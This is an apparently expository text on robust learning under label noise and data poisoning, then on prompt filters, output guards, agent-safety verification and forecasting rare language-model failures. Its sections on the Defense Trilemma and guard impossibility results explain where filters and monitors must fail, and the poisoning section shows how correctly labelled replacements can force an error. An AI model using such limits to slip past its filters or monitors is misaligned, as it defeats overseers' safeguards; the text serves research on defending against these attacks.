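The argument assumes that the classifier always gives the disputed image the same label. A classifier that tosses a coin each time has a risk of 2.5% under either rule. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that randomising in this way can halve the lowest risk for every class with a finite VC dimension, using a reasonable number of examples. For a target risk of 5%, this raises the limit on the malicious rate from 4.8% to 9.1%.

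Blanc also notes that a fixed classifier can do about as well if no single input is common. It can toss a coin for each input in advance, and about half of the tosses will come out right. A single photograph rarely makes up 5% of a dataset, so the original limit is probably too pessimistic for images.

The table gives the lowest risk that a learner can guarantee with unlimited data and computation. It includes nasty noise, in which the adversary sees the whole training set and then chooses which examples to replace.

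| Noise at rate η | Fixed classifier | Randomised classifier | Both at η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips or Massart | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Malicious | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | $\tfrac12\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| Adversarial label noise | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ | 10% and 5% |
| Nasty | $2\eta$ | $\tfrac32\,\eta$ | 10% and 7.5% |

Adversarial label noise does more damage than malicious noise at the same rate, even though the adversary can change only labels, because the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. If 100 of 1,000 examples show the disputed image, changing 50 of their labels makes the two rules indistinguishable, and the risk is 10%. A malicious adversary gets a random selection and has to leave most of the correct labels in place.

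Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, studied how much the choice between malicious and nasty noise matters to efficient algorithms. If an algorithm has to work for every data distribution, any problem that can be learned efficiently with malicious noise can also be learned efficiently with nasty noise at the same rate, though with a higher risk. For a known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some problems can be learned efficiently at a certain rate of malicious noise, but no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy on them with nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate.

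### Massart noise

Massart noise flips no label more often than random flips at the cap would. With unlimited computing power, it does not prevent learning, because the true rule still disagrees with the fewest labels on average. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the VC dimension.

Efficient algorithms have more trouble, because uneven label flips distort averages. Suppose each input has two independent Gaussian features, and the true label is the sign of the first. A simple learner averages the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. If every label has the same 40% chance of being wrong, the average still points along the first feature, so the classifier is correct.

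Now suppose the 40% chance applies only where the two features have the same sign, and all other labels are correct. Half as many labels are wrong, but the average points in the direction $(0.6, -0.4)$. The boundary tilts by about 34 degrees, so the classifier mislabels 19% of inputs.

More careful algorithms avoid this error on Gaussian inputs, but not on every distribution. Results on Massart noise usually measure error against the noisy labels, so even the true rule has an error, called OPT, equal to the average flip rate. If 1% of inputs have a flip rate of 10% and the rest have none, OPT is 0.1%. For halfspaces on arbitrary distributions, the lowest error that known efficient algorithms guarantee is about the cap on the flip rate, here 10%. Until 2019, no known efficient algorithm could guarantee even 49% error with a cap of 1%.

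This gap is probably unavoidable. Diakonikolas and Kane proved that no efficient statistical-query algorithm for halfspaces can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of η, even when OPT is close to zero. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) extended this to all efficient algorithms, assuming that Learning with Errors, a problem used in modern cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

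#### Halfspaces with a margin

The comparison with random flips is more favourable if every input lies at least a distance γ, the margin, from the true boundary. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gave an efficient algorithm that reaches an error of $\eta + \varepsilon$ under Massart noise with about $1/(\gamma\varepsilon)^2$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The best known efficient algorithms for random flips need the same number. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 40,000, compared with 80 million for the previous best algorithm that also outputs a halfspace.

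The algorithm takes one example at a time and adjusts its weights $w$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \lambda\,\big(y - (1-2\eta)\,\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x)\big)\,\frac{x}{|w\cdot x| + \gamma},$$

where $y = \pm 1$ is the noisy label and λ is the step size. Inputs near the current boundary count most, and the γ in the denominator keeps their steps from becoming too large.

Leaving out that γ makes it easier to see why the algorithm tolerates uneven flips. The inner product of the average step with $w$ is 2(η − err), where err is the current error, so it is negative as long as the error is above η. The inner product with the true weights is never negative, because no flip rate exceeds η. On average, small steps therefore bring $w$ closer to the true weights until the error falls to about η.

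The phrase "no harder than random" leaves out how the guaranteed error compares with the best possible error, OPT. With random flips, OPT equals η, so the algorithm can get as close to OPT as one likes. With Massart noise, OPT can be far below η, but the algorithm is still only guaranteed an error close to η.

### Assumptions that raise the tolerable malicious rate

The Kearns–Li limit assumes nothing about the distribution of clean inputs, so the adversary can choose one that puts probability exactly ε on the disputed image. Assumptions that rule out such distributions can raise the limit. They also help efficient algorithms, which may otherwise tolerate only error rates far below the limit. The table shows the malicious error rates that efficient algorithms for halfspaces can tolerate in $d$ dimensions, up to constant factors.

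| Assumption about clean data | Tolerable malicious rate |
|---|---|
| None | $\varepsilon/d$ |
| Margin γ | $\varepsilon\gamma\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$ |
| Log-concave distribution | $\varepsilon$ |
| Margin and a mixture of log-concave clusters | a constant |

A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, as with a Gaussian. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) proved that when clean data follow such a distribution, an existing algorithm needs only about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, which is close to optimal. The algorithm relies on the known spread of clean data. A few malicious examples can move the boundary much only if they lie far out in some direction, which raises the variance in that direction. The algorithm gives suspicious examples less weight until the variance falls to the level expected from clean data.

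Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, combined this weighting with a margin and proved the first constant tolerable rate, which depends on neither ε nor the size of the margin. But the proved rate is only $2^{-32}$, or about one example in four billion, and it exceeds the Kearns–Li limit only if the target error is also below about one in four billion. The proof also requires a large margin. For a target error of 5%, every clean input's distance from the boundary must be at least 59 times the largest standard deviation allowed within a cluster. Shen did not try to optimise the constants, but expects that this approach can improve the rate only slightly.

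Such guarantees fail if the data do not fit the assumption. In *testable learning*, the algorithm therefore tests the data and may reject them. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) applies this approach to Massart noise.

### Poisoning with correct labels

An adversary can do damage without a single wrong label. Mahloujifar and colleagues derived this from concentration of measure by treating a training set of $m$ independent examples as one point with $m$ coordinates. Suppose that a training set drawn at random has a probability $p$ of producing a classifier that mislabels a particular image. By the Hamming-distance bound, nearly every training set is then only a few replacements away from one that produces this error. An adversary can raise the probability of the error to $1-\gamma$, where γ is now the remaining chance of a correct label, by replacing at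 most

$$\sqrt{m \ln\frac{1}{p\,\gamma}}$$

examples with other correctly labelled ones.

With 50,000 examples, 679 replacements (1.4%) are enough to raise the probability from 1% to 99%. If the 679 replacements were instead drawn at random from the same distribution as the original examples, the probability would still be 1%, because the result would be another random training set.

The theorem assumes the error has a reasonable chance of happening without an attack. If its probability were $e^{-500}$, the formula would allow about 5,000 replacements, or 10% of the data. The adversary must also see the whole training set before choosing replacements, and the proof gives no efficient way to find them. The result covers learners that always build the same classifier from the same data. In earlier attacks where the adversary had to choose each replacement without seeing later examples, the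 error rose only in proportion to the share of examples replaced.

### Which kind real labelling errors resemble

Ordinary labelling mistakes are closest to Massart noise. People are more likely to mislabel an ambiguous picture than a clear one, so the error rate varies between images, but nobody chooses the errors to mislead the learner. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite uneven error rates in human annotation as a reason to prefer the Massart model to random flips.

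*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) studied real mistakes by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) judges that artificial noise models, though widely used for testing, do not adequately represent real labelling errors. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses image corruptions to produce label errors that vary between images of the same class. Mild corruptions generally came closer than severe ones to the pattern of human disagreement in CIFAR-10H.

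Massart noise only approximates natural labelling errors. If most people mistake a picture for another class, its error rate is above the limit of one half that Massart noise assumes, and collecting more labels from similar people would reinforce the mistake. A network that memorises wrong labels also loses the benefit of averaging and, under the law of robustness, needs more parameters to stay smooth.

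Errors can also come in bursts, which breaks the assumption that they are independent. Kearns and Li had in mind both attackers and accidents of this kind, such as transmission equipment that malfunctions repeatedly for a short time. Their malicious model covers such bursts but overstates the harm they are likely to do, because a fault is unlikely to put every error exactly where two plausible rules disagree.

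## Text inputs and language models

A language model reads its input, the prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The smallest edit adds, removes or replaces one token, but the number of edits is not a reliable measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and preserve it. Text therefore has no agreed perturbation radius. Studies of ordinary errors instead use a list of permitted edits, while security research may allow an attacker to write any prompt.

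### Which geometric theorems survive

The theorems about Gaussians, spheres and cubes need inputs that vary continuously. Text doesn't, even though a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, because most points between those lists match no token. The theorem for Hamming distance, which counts changed positions, allows discrete inputs, but Mahloujifar and colleagues state it only for independent coordinates, and the words of a text depend on one another.

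This dependence can make the theorem fail completely. Suppose all prompts are 1,000 words long, half are in English and half in Russian, and a classifier errs on exactly the Russian ones. If the words were independent and the error rate were still 50%, changing 73 words would be enough to reach an error from 99% of prompts. Here, reaching an error from an English prompt means turning it into a Russian one, which takes about 1,000 changes. Short prompts get a weak bound even if their words are independent. For 20-word prompts and a clean risk of 1%, the theorem guarantees an error for 99% of inputs only if 14 words can be changed.

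*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proved that an efficient algorithm can find the changes when coordinates are independent. Since training examples are usually independent, this also means that the earlier poisoning attack with correct labels can be carried out efficiently. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) had proved a weaker version under the same assumption.

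Etesami and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent sequences, but only if everything after a changed item is regenerated to fit it. In the bilingual example, one Russian word at the start would make the rest of the prompt Russian. This assumption fits a protocol in which people respond to earlier messages, but not edits to a finished text.

### The Defense Trilemma

A different argument does not count edits at all. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study filters that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Let $f(x)$ score how harmful the model's behaviour is on prompt $x$, and let $\tau$ be a threshold. A prompt is safe if $f(x) < \tau$ and unsafe if $f(x) > \tau$. A filter $D$, which turns prompts into prompts, may have three properties:

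- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Preserved utility: $D(x) = x$ for every safe prompt.
- Completeness: $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt.

The theorem assumes that $f$ is continuous, that safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and that the prompt space is connected (all in one piece). Under these assumptions, no filter can have all three properties.

1. The filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave unchanged any prompt that safe prompts come arbitrarily close to.
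2. The safe region cannot contain its whole edge, because it would then be a separate piece of the space. Some prompt $z$ is therefore on the edge but not safe.
3. Safe prompts come arbitrarily close to $z$, so its score is exactly $\tau$. The filter leaves $z$ unchanged, so it is not complete.

For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x) = x$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The filter is continuous and leaves 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged, so it must also leave 0.5 unchanged.

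The failure that the theorem guarantees can be mild. In the example, a filter that lowers every score above 0.5 to exactly 0.5 is continuous and preserves utility, and no rewritten prompt scores above the threshold. If developers set the threshold slightly below the level of real harm, this filter prevents all the harm. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed failure is harmless when behaviour at the threshold is benign.

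They also prove a stronger result under further conditions. Suppose the filter stretches distances by a factor of at most $K$, and its rewrites change the score by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance moved. Since $z$ stays put, a prompt at distance $t$ from $z$ moves by at most $(K+1)t$. Any prompt with

$$f(x) > \tau + \ell(K+1)t$$

therefore stays unsafe, and if one such prompt exists, so does a whole region of them. But $\ell$ depends on the filter. If any of its rewrites changes the score at the steepest rate found anywhere in the space, no prompt can meet this condition.

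The experiments give little evidence that practical filters leave such a region. The researchers sorted prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo into 82 grid cells, 66 of them unsafe. In the most informative test, the filter moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that lowers the score fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe. All three did, but 65 others were also unsafe after filtering, as one would expect from movement in that direction. A discontinuous filter that could move prompts up to eight grid steps left no cell unsafe.

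### Whether the premises hold for prompts

A computer has checked the proofs, so the dispute is about the premises. The hardest premise to defend is that the space of prompts is connected, because real prompts are separate strings with nothing between them. Every filter on such a space is continuous, and the theorem fails. The paper gives a counterexample with one safe prompt and one unsafe prompt, where a filter that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one has all three properties.

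Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of observed scores fits some continuous function on a connected space. That is true, but the filter may then fail only at a point in the larger space that is not a real prompt. If the only real prompts are at 0 and 1, for instance, the failure can be at 0.5.

They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete filter that preserves safe prompts must map two different prompts to the same one. The model then cannot distinguish an original safe prompt from a replacement, so any system that logs attacks has to run before the filter. The filter can still remove every failure.

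The theorem assumes continuity, so it does not apply when a system can refuse to answer. A filter that passes some prompts and refuses others must switch abruptly between the two responses at some point. Shafahi's group noted a similar exception for image classifiers that may answer "don't know". Bhatt and colleagues exclude blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters and safety training from their result.

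A filter can also be continuous and complete if it gives up a little utility. In the example on the line, a filter that lowers every score above 0.4 to 0.4 has both properties, and of the safe prompts, it alters only those between 0.4 and 0.5. If a filter may change safe prompts' scores by at most $\varepsilon$, some threshold prompt still scores at least $\tau - \varepsilon$ after filtering, so allowing only small changes leaves only a small margin below the threshold.

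### Limits on recognising harm

Other theorems limit how well a filter can recognise harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under a cryptographic assumption that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish prompts that cause harmful behaviour from innocent ones. They argue that filters are normally weaker than the models they guard, because a filter of equal power could replace the model. They concede that the model in their proof is contrived. Like the hardness results of Bubeck's group for classifiers, the theorem proves only that bad cases exist, and deployed models may not be among them.

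*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers guards that check a model's output. If the model can produce every finite string, a guard that makes no mistakes exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. For many policies, no such algorithm exists. For example, the output might be a program that does something harmful only if a long calculation finishes, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a calculation will finish.

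This limit disappears if outputs have a maximum length, because a finite list of forbidden outputs then exists in principle. The limit also sets no minimum on average error. Amer and colleagues point out that some finite collection of outputs covers, say, 99.9% of ordinary use. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs in that collection never passes a forbidden output, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. However, no single algorithm can build such guards for every collection.

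Low average error does not protect against an adversary. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time, a forbidden output gets through about once in 100,000 uses, even if the guard almost never errs in ordinary use.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents, which are language models that can run programs. No algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases probably take impractically long. Some policies are still enforceable. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly if it sees every action and can stop it.

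### Typing errors, formatting and paraphrase

None of these theorems predicts how often ordinary variation in wording causes errors, so that has to be measured. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) edited the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows the accuracy lost to the most damaging edit of each kind, in percentage points averaged over the benchmarks, so typical losses are smaller.

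| Model | Typing and other word-level errors | Stray characters before and after the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models, both from 2025, were about as sensitive to word-level errors as the open ones. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average loss on the worst word-level edits only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The small losses under paraphrase may understate how sensitive the models are to rewording, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. Romanou and colleagues also found that combining two edits could lower a small Qwen model's score on one benchmark by up to about 45%.

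Realistic typing errors do less damage than random ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, simulated typing slips on keyboards for 12 languages and tested 18 open models. With one error for every ten words, the largest Gemma model lost 3.7% of its average score and the smallest lost 9.9%. Performance was fairly robust on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but fell more on mathematics.

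One Gemma model solved 42.7% of mathematics problems with four errors for every ten words when the errors were based on the keyboard layout, and 26.0% when they were random. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data already contains realistic errors. The Gemma model solved 36.2% when the errors came from Wikipedia's edit history, although some of those edits also changed the meaning.

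#### Average and worst wording

Paraphrase looks far more harmful when a model must answer every version of a question correctly. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with each problem reworded about 20 times on average. On school mathematics, Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the problems as originally worded, 38.2% under every wording, and 99.2% under at least one.

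Repeated draws explain much of this gap. If failures were independent, a failure rate of about 4.4% per rewording would lower 93.4% to 38.2% over 20 rewordings. The kind of rewording also matters. Across all models and benchmarks, adding white space made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while splitting a problem into smaller questions made 48.9% wrong.

Some of those rewordings may have lost information. In the paper's abridged example of a split problem, the questions about the thickness of four books don't include the measurements, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. A language model checked that each rewording kept the same answer, but Thakur and colleagues did not compare its judgements with people's.

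Other studies found that average results change little when prompts are paraphrased. *PersistBench* (2026) reworded 50 test cases on the misuse of remembered personal details. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices over 262 reworded prompts, but did not extend that conclusion to arbitrary rewording.

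Average accuracy can stay stable even when many individual answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, so the changes partly cancel. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Rewording the model's instructions changed between 11% and 16% of 1,000 labels, depending on the rewording.

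### Forecasting rare failures

A failure too rare to appear in testing can still occur once a model handles billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from a much smaller sample. Language models choose their words partly at random, so every query has some probability $p$ of producing a given unwanted behaviour, even if no failure has yet occurred. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only the riskiest $1/n$ of queries reach. For large $n$, the method assumes a power law,

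$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

and fits the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest queries in the sample.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries each fail with a probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% with a probability of at least one in 10,000. A tenfold increase in $n$ then lowers $-\ln Q$ by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases, each lowering it by another third, bring it to 4.1. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore fail about 1.7% of the time, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failure. The chance of at least one failure in deployment then follows from the repeated-draws calculation, with a different probability for each query.

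Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the samples, so a forecast for billions of requests would extrapolate much further. The method also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. That assumption is reasonable for steady ordinary use but not for attackers who adapt to the model, and it can also fail when people start using the model in new ways.

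A forecast gives the probability of a failure but does not show what the failure will look like, so *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic examples of rare behaviours before deployment. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples responses until genuine examples appear and then trains the model on them. The rarer the behaviour, the more responses this baseline has to sample before training can start.
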